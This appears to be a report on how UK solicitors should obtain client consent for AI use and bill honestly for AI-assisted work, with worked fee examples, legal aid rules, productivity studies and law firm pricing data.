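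In *How we use AI*, the intellectual property firm Abel Imray undertakes to tell clients when AI has made "a material contribution" to work it delivers to them or files for them. This tells clients about actual use of AI, whereas most terms describe only possible use. But a client told only on delivery can no longer decide whether the firm should use AI for that work, so this notice works best with an explanation at the start.

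Business clients can impose their own terms. Many issue outside counsel guidelines, which set conditions for the law firms they hire, and hold panel reviews to choose which firms to use. Vytenis Sakalas, whose company Moterra installs Claude for law firms, expects clients to use both to ask where their data goes (*The AI question law firms should answer before a client asks it*, Legal Futures, 2026). He says they usually ask next what happens if the AI supplier stops trading. He recommends that firms be able to say where their AI runs, whether anyone trains AI on client material, who in the firm can see each matter and who keeps the logs.

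LexisNexis' *Can your firm explain how it uses AI?* describes clients who ask, in questionnaires or by email, how AI contributed to a particular piece of work. Raconteur's *Five practical steps for safe and secure AI-enabled legal work* says that companies' legal departments must be able to request an audit trail showing the prompts, who reviewed the output and how the output affected decisions. A firm that kept no such records during the case would find them difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

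Sakalas and LexisNexis both sell products to firms facing these questions, so they have an interest in making the demand look large. Still, a client's conditions can matter more than the Law Society's categories. If a bank's guidelines are part of its contract with a firm and forbid using AI without written approval, the firm needs that approval even to summarise a document in a secure system.

There is less evidence about what individuals want to know. The Law Society suggested in 2021 that clients with a straightforward house purchase may be less keen to discuss their solicitor's technology, while a company in a complex merger may want a say and have audit requirements. That is plausible, but the Law Society consulted law firms, technology providers, trade associations and regulators, and lists no clients. A house buyer may not mind which program checks the lease but may mind a great deal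 if a chatbot answers when the purchase is about to collapse.

### Refusal and withdrawal

If a use needs a client's consent, the client can refuse it. The Law Society's 2021 principles, again drawing on the ABA, warned that refusal might raise the cost of a matter because people would do more of the work by hand. Firms should explain this at the outset and as the matter progresses. A warning about cost is fair if the figure is realistic, but if a firm exaggerates the difference to get a signature, the consent is neither properly informed nor really voluntary.

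Firms give clients different amounts of choice over uses for which consent is probably unnecessary. Barker Brettell, a firm of patent attorneys, lets clients opt out of AI at any time by telling their usual contact. Geldards invites clients to discuss any concerns and offers to consider "any reasonable preferences", which leaves the decision with the firm. Both approaches seem compatible with the Law Society's advice, since telling clients about a secure tool does not give them a veto over its use. But a firm that intends to use the tool even if the client objects should say so before the client engages the firm.

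It also has to be clear what the client is refusing. A firm that promised to use no AI at all might break that promise by using a search engine or a legal database, to take Artificial Lawyer's examples from 2021. A narrower agreement, such as "we will not put your documents into generative AI tools", is easier to keep and probably closer to what most clients mean.

If the client refuses consent before the work starts, the firm can usually decline the matter. Once a case is under way, a solicitor generally needs good reason to stop acting and must give reasonable notice. A client's refusal to let the firm upload confidential papers to an insecure tool would hardly be a good reason.

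Clients may also change their minds. The firm can then stop putting new material into the tool and ask the provider to delete what it holds, subject to the provider's exceptions. Training is much harder to reverse, because removing a client's documents from the training data doesn't remove what the model has already learned from them. The firm should explain this before the client agrees to training. For ordinary use, a model policy published by the IARDC, the regulator of lawyers in Illinois, has the client give written notice and the firm record the preference prominently in the file. Without that note, a colleague who takes over the file could easily upload more documents, unaware that the client had objected.

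### Vulnerable clients and other people in the file

Some clients cannot easily give informed consent. The SRA's Code for solicitors requires them to take account of a client's attributes, needs and circumstances. An asylum seeker with little English may need an interpreter to explain what an AI provider does with a document. A client in police custody may agree to anything the solicitor suggests. If a client lacks the mental capacity to decide, the firm would have to ask whoever has legal authority to decide for them.

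The rules for costs lawyers, who specialise in legal bills, are more explicit. CLSB's *Ethics Hub*, their regulator's website, explains that the client must consent in writing to disclosure of confidential information, and that the lawyer must reasonably believe the client can give informed consent. Solicitors' rules do not use these words, but a solicitor who doubts that a client understands should not rely on a signature. It is usually better to choose a secure tool, so that the client does not have to make a difficult decision about data storage during a crisis.

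More than one person may also have to agree. If a firm acts jointly for a couple buying a house, one partner's consent does not obviously cover the other's financial records. If the client is a company, the firm needs consent from someone with authority to give it, who may not be the employee who sends the documents.

Under data protection law, a client cannot consent on behalf of other people in the file. Court rules also limit the use of documents received through disclosure, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side shows the other its relevant documents. A party may generally use these documents only for that case, unless the court has read or referred to them in a public hearing, or the court or the other side gives permission.

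That rule should allow a firm to summarise an opponent's emails in a secure tool for the same case, but training a general model on them afterwards looks like a different purpose. So even if a former client agreed to let a firm use an old litigation file for training, the firm might first have to remove a large part of it.

### Clients' own use of AI

The Law Society suggests that solicitors encourage clients to disclose their own AI use. A client who receives a long letter of advice may paste it into a chatbot and ask for a simpler version, and an opponent could then argue that the client had given up the letter's confidentiality. It is uncertain whether a solicitor's careless upload can waive privilege, but there is much less doubt when the client uploads the letter. Ellis Jones' *Open-Source AI* (2026) warns of an "irreversible loss" of privilege. It relies on the Upper Tribunal's remarks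 about ChatGPT, which did not settle the point, but the risk is enough to justify a warning.

Firms have started to give clients instructions about their own use of AI. Rothera Bray's *Use of AI* asks clients not to share the firm's advice or documents with AI tools, and not to use AI to review legal advice the firm has given them. The reason it gives is that AI tools are "learning systems", which is too broad because many business tools do not train on what users enter. The instruction is safe, but some clients will want a second opinion whatever their solicitor tells them. A firm could reduce the temptation by writing shorter letters and offering to explain them.

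Geldards asks clients who have already used an AI tool on their matter to tell the firm as soon as possible, so it can assess the effect on confidentiality and privilege. It also asks clients not to use their own AI tools to record meetings. Firms that transcribe meetings themselves may find that request awkward to explain, though a client's free app and a firm's secure system can have very different terms.

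Evidence is another reason to ask clients whether they have used AI. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), the Civil Justice Council has recommended that parties declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports. If this becomes a rule, a solicitor will need to know whether a client's first account of a car accident, for example, came from memory or was tidied up by a chatbot. Asking is useful even without a rule, because a chatbot can add a date or motive the client never mentioned, and the client may not notice.

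Clients also use AI when they are unhappy with their lawyers. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about poor service, found that when people informally consult AI before complaining, it discourages them more often than it encourages them, as Rose (2026) reports in *LeO*. These clients may well show the chatbot the firm's letters or bills, and are unlikely to tell the firm.

Solicitors therefore have to ask clients about AI use in a way that makes an honest answer easy. A question such as "Have you used ChatGPT or anything similar to help with this?" at the first meeting, and again before the client signs a witness statement, is likely to work better than a warning in the terms of business. If the answer is yes, the solicitor should find out which account the client used and what they entered. Telling the client to delete the chat at once could be a mistake, because the client may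 have to preserve it if there is a dispute. The solicitor should consider that first and keep a copy if necessary.

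## What a firm may bill when it charges by time

A solicitor who charges by the hour keeps a running record of the work. Each entry shows the matter, the date, the time spent and a short description, such as "reviewing supply agreement". Most firms count in units of six minutes, a tenth of an hour, so at £300 an hour a unit costs the client £30. When a bill is due, the firm adds up each person's units and charges them at that person's rate. A partner usually checks the total and sometimes reduces it before the bill goes out.

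The hourly rate has to cover the lawyer's pay and the firm's overheads, such as rent, insurance and software. Firms record time that no single client should pay for, such as lawyers' training, as non-chargeable.

Bourton and colleagues expect AI to end hourly billing, though they concede it has survived "another year of six-minute units". Andrew Hogan, writing for the Law Society in July 2026, says much legal practice still uses time as its basic unit. He expects AI to weaken the link between time and fees most in repetitive work with a lot of text and documents, which firms could once comfortably charge by the hour.

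### "Actually and properly spent"

When fees depend on time, solicitors may record and bill only time "actually and properly spent", as Rose quotes the Law Society. "Actually" excludes hours nobody worked, including those AI saved. "Properly" is vaguer, but in its ordinary sense it excludes hours that were worked but that the matter did not need, such as when a second lawyer rereads a simple letter for no particular reason.

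If the client care letter allows it, the firm may charge for time its people spend:

- operating the AI system appropriately;
- reviewing and verifying the output;
- revising it;
- applying professional judgement.

A letter that says "we charge for the time our lawyers spend on your matter" probably covers all four, since a lawyer checking a summary is working on the matter. But some clients might not expect to pay for time spent writing instructions to a chatbot, so it is safer to mention AI. CLSB's *Using AI in your work*, the regulator's guidance for costs lawyers, says the client care letter, terms of engagement or privacy notice should reflect any use of AI. A solicitor could add: "If we use AI on your matter, we charge for the time we spend using it and checking its work, but not for the time it saves."

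Suppose a client asks a solicitor to review a long supply contract. Reviewing it by hand would take ten hours and cost the client £3,000 at £300 an hour. The solicitor instead uses a secure AI tool to pick out the main terms and compare them with the client's standard terms.

| Work with AI | Hours | Charge at £300 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating the tool | 0.5 | £150 |
| Checking its output against the contract | 2.5 | £750 |
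| Revising the result | 0.5 | £150 |
| Total | 3.5 | £1,050 |

The firm may bill £1,050. If it billed the old ten hours, it would overcharge the client by £1,950. It also could not record ten hours and then offer a 30% discount, because the Law Society's rule covers what firms record as well as what they bill, and the client would still pay £2,100, twice the proper amount.

Firms can also overcharge by accident. Lawyers often fill in their time sheets at the end of the day or week, and someone who thinks of a contract review as a ten-hour job may write down too much. Recording the time as the work happens avoids this.

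If the solicitor reviews the contract by hand, the rule does not reduce the ten hours they actually spend to the 3.5 hours that AI might have needed. Courts have so far been reluctant to make that kind of reduction. *AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026) describes a Patents Court case in which one side asked the court to cut the other's budget for searching and handing over documents because AI should make the work cheaper. Mr Justice Richards refused to cut it on that basis.

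### When AI makes the work slower

In the example, checking takes 2.5 of the 3.5 hours. A firm cannot skip it to reduce the bill, because solicitors remain accountable for what AI produces. The CLSB tells costs lawyers more directly that they are likely to breach its code if they rely on AI output without reviewing and verifying it.

Sometimes checking an AI tool's output takes longer than doing the work by hand. For example, a solicitor could review a short but heavily negotiated patent licence by hand in two hours, for £600. Instead, the solicitor spends 0.2 hours running the tool and finds that its summary has confused two definitions. They no longer trust the rest, so they spend 2.5 hours comparing every line of the summary with the licence and another 0.5 hours rewriting it. The total is 3.2 hours, or £960.

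The solicitor actually spent all of that time, but it is less clear that they spent it properly. That probably depends on what they could reasonably have expected. Trying a tool that usually works on such documents seems reasonable, as does a short failed attempt, but carrying on once reading the licence would obviously be quicker does not. The simplest course is to bill £600 and treat the other £360 as the firm's cost of finding out what the tool is bad at. The client asked for a review of the licence and probably had no say in which software the firm used.

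Clients can also add to the hours a firm bills. didlaw complains in *AI will inflate your legal fees* that clients increase their own bills by generating pages of AI output and sending them to the law firm to read. Its lawyers have started asking clients whether they really want the firm to read this material. HJA warns in its terms that it will charge in the normal way for checking and correcting AI-sourced material from clients.

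Charging for time spent on AI material that a client sends seems fair if the client knows about it in advance. A solicitor usually has to read what a client sends and verify any case the client wants to rely on. But if a client sends 40 pages of chatbot advice about an unfair dismissal, a solicitor who reads it all without consulting the client and then bills three hours would find the charge harder to justify than one who first asked which points mattered.

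### What legal aid pays for

The Legal Aid Agency, which runs legal aid in England and Wales, sets out a similar rule in *Using Artificial Intelligence*, an undated guidance page.

The page reminds firms that do legal aid work that their bills must be "a true reflection of the work that was undertaken". A firm that used AI should not bill the time the solicitor would have taken without it. Firms may claim only for work they "actually and reasonably" did, and they must have evidence of the time. Both requirements come from the agency's standard civil and crime contracts, so they bind firms in a way the practice note does not. A firm that ignores them breaks its contract with the agency that pays it.

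The agency goes into more detail than the Law Society about AI summaries. A solicitor who has AI summarise documents should not claim for reviewing the documents personally, but can claim reasonable time for reading the summary and checking it against the documents. If this would take longer than reviewing the documents without a summary, the agency does not consider it a reasonable use of time, and allows only what is reasonable and proportionate.

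For example, a solicitor in a child protection case might need eight hours to read the social services file. If reading an AI summary takes one hour and verifying it takes two, the solicitor claims three hours. If verifying it takes nine hours instead, the total is ten, and the agency would presumably pay for no more than eight.

The limit may matter quite often. A solicitor can check a summary's statements fairly quickly if each has a page reference, but finding what the summary omits may mean reading the whole file. When one missed sentence could matter, the solicitor may therefore be unable to save time safely by using AI. AI is probably more useful for drafting a first chronology or finding every mention of a particular doctor.

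The agency applies the same approach to "non-routine letters", for which solicitors should claim only the time they spend on the substantive content. A letter explaining a client's options after a failed appeal would be one. Legal aid usually pays a set amount for each routine letter, such as a note confirming an appointment, however long it takes. The guidance does not cover routine letters, so a firm that uses AI to write them can presumably still claim the set amount for each one the case needs.

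The guidance does not specify what form evidence of AI work should take. For advocates in Crown Court cases, the Legal Aid Agency's *Getting paid first time* recommends detailed attendance notes and, for special preparation, clear work logs. A similar log for AI work could record which documents went into the tool, how long the solicitor spent on the tool's summary and which pages they checked. An entry such as "Reviewing file, 3 hours" would not show whether the solicitor had read the file or a summary of it.

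These records add to an existing burden. Resolution's *Legal Aid Newsletter* (2026) mentions that the Law Society has commissioned research into the cost of legal aid billing and supervision requirements. The agency may also reject a claim if the records are poor. ARC Costs uses this risk to advertise its billing service in *Legal Aid Billing Rates*.

A firm that calls itself the UK's largest legal aid provider says AI saves time and costs, according to Legal Futures' *AI playing "vital role" in managing legal aid work*. Where the agency pays by the hour, taxpayers benefit from the saving in billed time under its rule.

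### The duties behind the rule

The Law Society's billing rule applies duties that solicitors already had. According to LexisNexis' *Information on costs*, the SRA rarely makes rules limiting what law firms can charge. A firm can generally charge £300 or £600 an hour if the client agrees, but it must be truthful about the hours it worked.

A time entry is a statement of fact. If it shows ten hours when the solicitor worked 3.5, the bill misleads the client, which breaches paragraph 1.4 of the SRA's Code. Knowingly recording the false figure also breaches the Principles that require honesty and integrity. These are breaches even if the client expected to pay £3,000 or the advice was excellent.

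To decide whether someone was dishonest, a court or disciplinary tribunal first establishes what the person knew or believed about the facts. It then asks whether ordinary decent people would consider the conduct dishonest. A trainee who misremembers an afternoon's work has been careless rather than dishonest, but a partner who knows that the team finished in 3.5 hours and changes the entry to 10 has almost certainly been dishonest.

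In *Bolton v Law Society*, a leading 1990s case, the Court of Appeal said that solicitors who had acted dishonestly would almost invariably be struck off, which ends their career as solicitors. The case did not concern time sheets, but the principle applies to any dishonesty. It would be very hard to argue that a false time entry is less serious because AI was involved.

Managers may share the blame when lawyers bill for time they didn't work. Many firms give their lawyers a yearly target for chargeable hours. If AI saves an associate 6.5 hours on every contract and the target stays the same, the associate has to find more work or may be tempted to record false hours. A firm that told its staff to record "standard times" for AI-assisted tasks would create a worse problem, because every bill based on those times could be false.

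Paragraph 8.7 of the Code also requires solicitors to give clients the best possible information about how they will price a matter and what it is likely to cost, at the start and as the matter progresses. LexisNexis describes inadequate costs estimates as one of the most common causes of client complaints. If a firm estimates £3,000 for the supply contract and then decides to use AI, it should revise the estimate once it has a reasonable idea of the new figure. The client might want to spend the difference on something else, such as negotiating a better price.

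### Separate charges for AI

The Law Society allows a firm to charge for an AI tool as well as for its lawyers' time if the firm explains the charge clearly and agrees it with the client in advance. An "AI fee" that first appears on the final bill would not meet that condition, however small.

The firm should explain what the charge is for. If a supplier charges the firm £40 to process the supply contract, the firm could tell the client before uploading it that the review will cost about £1,050 for the lawyer's time plus £40 for the tool. A flat monthly subscription is harder to divide between matters. A firm that pays £20,000 a year for a tool and uses it on 2,000 matters could justify about £10 a matter, but it would need to check that its hourly rate did not already include the cost, so that clients do not pay for the software twice.

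A firm should also take care over how it labels the charge. Solicitors usually list "disbursements" (payments to third parties on the client's behalf, such as court fees) separately on a bill. A payment for processing one client's documents might qualify, but the firm's general subscription looks more like an overhead. If a firm adds a profit to the supplier's price, it should not describe the total as the cost of the tool. A firm that charged the client £1,950 for software that had cost it £40, to get back to the old £3,000, would have to be open about it, and few clients would agree.

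A High Court decision of 19 November 2026 may encourage firms to try separate charges. Rose (2026), *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*, reports in Legal Futures that two people who had won their case without a lawyer recovered £1,488 for an AI subscription. Lee explains that they were tenants in their seventies who had challenged a possession order. They took out the subscription specifically for the case, borrowing the money to pay £124 a month for a year, and used it for legal research and to prepare submissions. Mr Justice Sweeting allowed the subscription but substantially reduced their claim for their own time.

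The ruling is of limited help to law firms. It decided what the losing housing association had to pay the tenants, who had no solicitor, so it does not settle what a solicitor may charge a client. It would be more useful to a firm that bought a tool for a single large case and told the client about the cost beforehand, but most firms buy AI for their whole practice.

### Harder cases

Billing in six-minute units works badly for short AI tasks. If a solicitor charging £300 an hour asks a tool one short question on each of ten matters and finishes in ten minutes, the time is worth £50. At one unit per matter, the firm records an hour and charges £300. Rounding up is an old convention, and the courts' costs rules generally allow six minutes for a routine letter or email. But the practice is hard to reconcile with the words "actually spent" when the solicitor did not work for most of the unit.

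A firm can probably still defend charging a minimum unit of time if the client has agreed to it and the firm adds together short tasks on the same matter before rounding. It could not defend splitting one piece of work into five prompts and charging a unit for each. Firms that expect many very short tasks could record them by the minute, which their software can probably do already.

A firm that charges by time cannot count the hours an AI agent runs unattended as chargeable time. Suppose a solicitor spends half an hour setting up an agent to extract renewal dates from 600 leases. The agent runs for seven hours overnight, and the solicitor spends five hours the next day checking the results. The chargeable time is 5.5 hours, because nobody worked during the other seven. If the firm wants to be paid for the computing, it needs to agree a separate charge with the client.

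If the solicitor actually supervises the agent for part of the run, that time can be chargeable, since the Law Society wants closer oversight of more autonomous systems. A solicitor who drafts another client's will while the agent runs in the background should bill that time only once, to the other client.

Time spent learning a tool is mostly an overhead, like a course on a new case management system. The lawyer will use the skill for other clients, so the client whose matter comes first should not have to pay for it. But preparing the tool for one matter, for example by entering a client's list of acceptable contract terms, is part of operating it for that client. A lawyer who takes two hours over a task that a trained colleague would finish in 20 minutes should probably bill about 20 minutes.

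Failed prompts are similar to legal research that leads nowhere, which solicitors can usually charge for if the line of research was sensible. Rephrasing a question two or three times seems to be a normal part of using AI, but an hour spent prompting a tool after it is clear that it cannot read the client's scanned documents is not time properly spent. A firm also should not charge for repairing its own mistakes. Finding an invented case before filing a document is part of checking, but if the firm files the document unchecked and has to write to the judge to apologise, it should not charge the client for the letter.

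The last difficulty is billing for work that a firm reuses. Suppose a firm spends eight hours preparing instructions that make an AI tool review shop leases well, and bills those hours to the client who needed the first review. A second client's lease then takes one hour. The firm may bill the second client for that hour and any time spent adapting the instructions, but not for the original eight hours, which it spent on the first client's matter. Solicitors have long faced the same question with standard documents, but AI increases how often a firm can reuse the work, and so how much it could overcharge.

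If the firm always meant to use the instructions for all its clients, it is less obvious that the first client should pay for all eight hours. The instructions then look more like an investment in the practice, and it is fairer to bill the first client only for what their lease needed. The firm could try to recover the rest through an agreed technology charge, a higher rate or a fixed fee.

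## Fixed fees, higher rates and who keeps the saving

The Law Society's billing rule limits the hours a firm may charge for but not the hourly rate, and the passages on charging that Rose quotes from the practice note give no rule for fixed fees. A firm that used AI to review the supply contract in 3.5 hours instead of ten can therefore agree a higher hourly rate or a fixed fee with the client, and earn more than £1,050 from the job without billing for time nobody worked.

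To earn its old fee of £3,000 from 3.5 hours' work, the firm would have to charge about £857 an hour. If it agreed a fixed fee of £2,000 instead, the client would save £1,000 and the firm would earn about £571 an hour.

The SRA's rules on honesty and price information still apply. The firm cannot raise its rate during the matter unless its terms allow this or the client agrees. It also cannot justify a £2,000 quote by telling the client that a lawyer will need seven hours if it expects the lawyer to need half that. A quote that mentions only the price is harder to criticise, because the client knows what they will pay. A firm that agreed £3,000 before it bought the tool can probably keep the whole fee, since it would have had to absorb the loss if the contract had taken 15 hours.

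### What each arrangement rewards

Suppose the AI tool misreads the contract's pricing schedules, and the solicitor needs eight hours in total to produce a reliable review. In the table, all eight hours count as properly spent.

| Arrangement | Client pays for 3.5 hours | Client pays for 8 hours | Firm earns per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £300 an hour | £1,050 | £2,400 | £300 in both cases |
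| £857 an hour | About £3,000 | About £6,860 | £857 in both cases |
| £300 an hour, capped at £2,000 | £1,050 | £2,000 | £300, falling to £250 |
| Fixed fee of £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £571, falling to £250 |

At £300 an hour, the client pays for the time lost to the tool's mistakes, although the review is still cheaper than it was by hand. The £857 rate is much worse for the client because it is based on AI saving time, and when it doesn't, the client pays more than twice the old price. A fixed fee moves that risk to the firm, which earns less than its usual £300 an hour if the work takes more than six hours and 40 minutes. With a cap, the firm takes the same risk but earns nothing extra when the work goes well.

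Hourly billing gives some firms little reason to work faster. A firm that charges £300 an hour loses £1,950 of income each time AI saves it 6.5 hours on a contract review. It can recover that income only if it has enough other work to fill the time. Above the Law, an American legal news site, doubts that most small firms do. It calculates that a lawyer charging $300 an hour who billed six to ten fewer hours a week would lose $86,000 to $144,000 a year.

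A fixed fee gives the firm a reason to work faster, even when that harms the client. If the solicitor cut the checking from 2.5 hours to one, the firm would earn £1,000 an hour instead of £571, and the client could not tell from the bill. A client could ask the firm to state in the quote what a lawyer will read in full and what they will only sample.

Solicitor News warns that a firm offering a fixed fee risks a dispute or unpaid work if it does not define the scope in writing and state what would change the price. It adds that a firm that has only measured hours does not know what a matter costs to run, and so cannot price one safely. For the supply contract, the quote might cover one round of review and set a further price for each new draft from the other side. It should not let the firm charge more because its AI tool made mistakes, since that would return that risk to the client.

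Hogan describes a bad fixed fee as "hourly billing in a fake moustache". An example would be a firm that multiplied the ten hours a job used to take by its £300 hourly rate and called the result a fixed fee. The client would know the price in advance but get no share of the saving.

### How much time AI saves in legal work

The fall from ten hours to 3.5 is only an illustration. In controlled studies of legal work, the time saved varies a good deal with the task and the tool's design.

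*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people reviewed American debt collection cases. A default judgment is a court's decision against a defendant who has not responded to the claim. The AI tool tested, Default Assistant, supports its output with highlighted passages and citations. People who used it worked faster and more accurately. This may be the first study to find significant improvements in both speed and accuracy when people use AI for a legal task.

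Earlier trials had more mixed results, according to the same paper. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 law students legal drafting assignments. Access to GPT-4 made the students much faster but changed the quality of their work little or not at all. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to read complaints, the documents that begin an American lawsuit. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students finished 30% sooner with no measured drop in quality. When they had only AI summaries, they were no faster and no better. One likely reason is that a careful reader checks a summary against the original, whereas someone reading highlighted text is already reading the original. This supports the Legal Aid Agency's doubts about whether summaries always save time.

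Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that checks whether datasets comply with their licences. The tool saved a lot of time, but only four lawyers took part and the study did not quantify changes in accuracy.

Checking limits the saving even if the AI works instantly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) analysed GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from many occupations. If a person reviews every output, the review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5 to at most 3.6 times. In the contract example, the solicitor spends 2.5 hours checking a contract review that originally took ten hours, so the speed-up is similarly limited to four times. A better model would raise this limit only if the solicitor could safely check less.

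Lijo also argues that time saved means little without a count of the errors that get through. The time itself is also hard to measure. He reanalysed an experiment by the research organisation METR in which AI had slowed software developers down. From the same 246 tasks, he calculated a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on exactly what he was estimating. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how AI affects speed now, but a client whose law firm quotes a percentage for time saved should still ask how the firm calculated it.

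Many firms may have no such figure. Thomson Reuters' *State of the UK Legal Market 2026* (2026) found that most UK law firms and companies' legal departments do not measure the impact of AI. A lack of evidence also defeated an argument about AI and fees in an American case in October 2026. Lee reports that a federal appeals court rejected the losing side's claim that the winners' fees should have been lower because their lawyers had used AI.

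### What clients ask for

Business clients have become more direct about wanting a share of the savings from AI. Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026) reports a discussion on the launch of the Chambers Advantage Index UK, from the legal directory publisher Chambers. James Kachel, general counsel (the most senior in-house lawyer) of the catering company Compass, said its legal spending on several acquisitions in recent years had not fallen far enough, even though its law firms had invested heavily in AI. He expects the successful firms to be those that become more efficient and "share the benefit with their client[s]".

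Fiona Day, deputy general counsel at Lloyds Banking Group, said the bank now asks firms whether they use AI and wants them to be open about the savings. She questioned how clients could keep justifying £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do what AI could do for a fraction of the cost. She thought prices might in future depend on risk or outcomes instead of time. Pia Sarma, deputy general counsel of News UK, did not want to pay for someone to attend a meeting and then spend hours typing up notes.

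American banks made similar demands in interviews with the Financial Times in September 2026. Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026) quotes Adam Meshel, global head of legal at Citigroup, as saying that if AI had reduced the hours on a matter, "our expectation is for costs to come down significantly per transaction". According to eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks* (2026), Goldman Sachs asked firms how much AI was saving them and expected a share of the savings.

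Morgan Stanley had a more specific plan to put most of its external legal work out to competitive bidding by the end of 2026, with alternatives to hourly billing such as fixed fees, according to its general counsel, Eric Grossman (HRD, *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*). Bidding would change what the bank pays more reliably than a request for openness. A firm bidding £2,000 for a contract review has to consider that a rival might bid £1,500, and the bank doesn't need to know how many hours either would spend.

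These companies can also do some of the work themselves instead of paying a law firm. Thomson Reuters found that 53% of UK corporate legal teams reported using AI across their organisation, compared with 35% of law firms. A legal department that reviews supply contracts with its own AI tool knows roughly how long the work takes and can stop sending it to outside lawyers.

Still, the people quoted all negotiate with law firms for a living, so they have good reason to publicly demand lower prices. Restructuring lawyers told 9fin, a financial news service, that AI savings now come up in most pitches, but that requests for discounts were at an early stage and hard to quantify.

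### What has happened to prices

Average prices have continued to rise. The accountancy firm PwC surveys the 100 largest UK law firms every year. The table combines its 2025 results, from Legal Futures' *Largest law firms raise rates by 10% but cut staff*, with its 2026 results, from *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms* (Rose, 2026).

| Firms ranked by income | Fees per chargeable hour, 2025 survey | Fees per chargeable hour, 2026 survey |
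| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | £496 | £509 |
| 11–25 | £336 | £381 |
| 26–50 | £289 | £308 |
| 51–100 | £262 | £264 |

PwC put the 2026 increases at between 2.6% and 6.6%. The table shows a much larger rise for firms ranked 11–25 and a smaller one for those ranked 51–100, probably because the bands did not contain the same firms in both years.

These figures are averages, not the rates firms quote to clients. According to the Law Gazette, PwC divides a firm's total income by its total chargeable hours. A fixed-fee job that AI makes quicker therefore raises the average, just as a higher hourly rate does. The £2,000 contract review would count as £571 an hour, more than the average at the ten largest firms. A rising average could mean that firms are keeping some of what AI saves, but it could equally come from higher salaries or a shift towards more expensive work.

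Rates were also rising before most lawyers used generative AI. At the ten largest firms, the average rate went up from £321 in 2019 to £449 in 2024, well ahead of inflation. The Law Gazette attributes this partly to competition for lawyers and the growth of American firms in London.

The top 100 firms estimate that AI could eventually save about 18% of chargeable hours, up from 16% in 2025 and 11% in 2024, according to Law360's *UK Firms' Fees On The Rise But AI Threatens Model, PwC Says*. A firm that sold 18% fewer hours would have to earn about 22% more per remaining hour to keep the same income. Recent fee increases are far smaller than that. Although two-thirds of the firms had introduced AI, only 8% told PwC that they had made money from it. It seems most likely that large firms have so far had little AI saving to keep or pass on.

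Smaller firms use more fixed fees. Clio, which sells software to law firms, found that fixed or flat fees covered 53% of matters at firms in the UK and Ireland, against 32% for hourly billing (Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026*). A count of matters gives a simple will the same weight as a three-year lawsuit, so the hourly share of firms' income could be much larger. Many solicitors charged fixed fees for wills and house purchases long before AI, so those fees may have nothing to do with it.

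Large US firms have mostly kept the hourly model. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Law Firms' Business Models* estimates that hourly billing makes up at least 80% of their fee arrangements. Billing rates at the 100 largest American firms rose by 9.8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Law Reporters' *Rising Expenses, AI Investments Offset Strong Demand and Billing Rate Growth*. Demand for legal work was also growing, which makes it easier for firms to refuse discounts and fill the hours AI frees with other work.

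Leaders at Norton Rose Fulbright described fixed and other alternative fees as a "viable win-win" in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*. But Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citi, told the Financial Times in September that she did not yet see a formal, firm-wide shift to such fees, though she thought one was likely.

### Who should get the saving

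Clients can argue that if they agree to pay for a lawyer's time, they should pay less when the work takes less of it. Under the Law Society's rule, they already get the saving if the hourly rate stays the same. The disagreement is about whether a firm may reasonably ask for a new price.

Firms point first to the cost of AI. BDO, another accountancy firm, predicts that clients will demand lower prices because the work takes fewer human hours. It calls this "untenable" for firms that have to pay for expensive AI (Legal Futures' *AI could transform law firm billing "beyond recognition"*). Consultants quoted in Law360's *Are Law Firms Losing Money On Generative AI?* heard the same complaint from firms, some of which were adding AI charges to their bills instead of passing on savings.

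Software costs alone support little of this argument. A Citi survey reported in Bloomberg Government's *How Big Law Is Preparing to Pay for the AI Onslaught* found that large firms spent 0.11% of their revenue on generative AI, equivalent to about £3.30 of a £3,000 fee. An innovation chief at one of those firms expected costs to rise in 2026 and 2027. Even if the tool cost £40 per contract, as in the earlier example, it would account for little of the £950 difference between the fixed fee and the hourly bill.

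Lawyers' time may be a much larger cost. A&O Shearman, a large international firm, has committed $1.1 billion to AI, mostly in lawyers' time rather than cash, according to LawFuel's *A&O Shearman's $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026). The firm gives up fees if those lawyers would otherwise have been working for paying clients, but the cost is lower than their normal rates imply if they would have been short of work. Clients can rarely tell which is the case, so they have reason to be sceptical of large investment figures.

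Liability is a better argument for a higher price. If the solicitor misses a clause that lets the supplier double its prices, the client may lose the same amount whether the review took ten hours or 3.5. The firm's possible liability and much of its rent therefore don't fall with the hours. The firm used to recover the review's share of these costs over ten hours and now has only 3.5. This justifies some increase in the hourly rate, but hardly an increase to £857 unless nearly all of the firm's costs stayed the same.

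Firms also say they sell judgement. Hogan retells a story about the barrister F. E. Smith, who read a four-foot pile of papers overnight and answered with a one-sentence opinion. The client valued Smith's ability to see the answer. Hogan argues that AI makes summaries and first drafts very cheap, so lawyers should charge for what remains valuable, such as knowing which point matters and when to settle.

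A client could answer that the £300 rate already paid for the solicitor's judgement. AI has not improved that judgement, so it is not obvious why an hour of it should now cost nearly three times as much. But large firms have traditionally made much of their profit by charging for many hours of junior lawyers' work, under the "leverage model" that eDiscovery Today describes. Without those routine hours, a firm must either charge more for expert advice or accept lower profits. Clients have no duty to protect those profits, but partners' advice may become more expensive even as the total bill falls.

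Letting a firm keep part of the saving seems easiest to justify under a fixed fee, because the firm takes the risk that the AI will fail. A large increase in the hourly rate is harder to defend because it leaves that risk with the client. The £2,000 fee divides the difference in a way that both sides might accept, but few clients will pay it if three other firms offer an equally careful review for £1,300.

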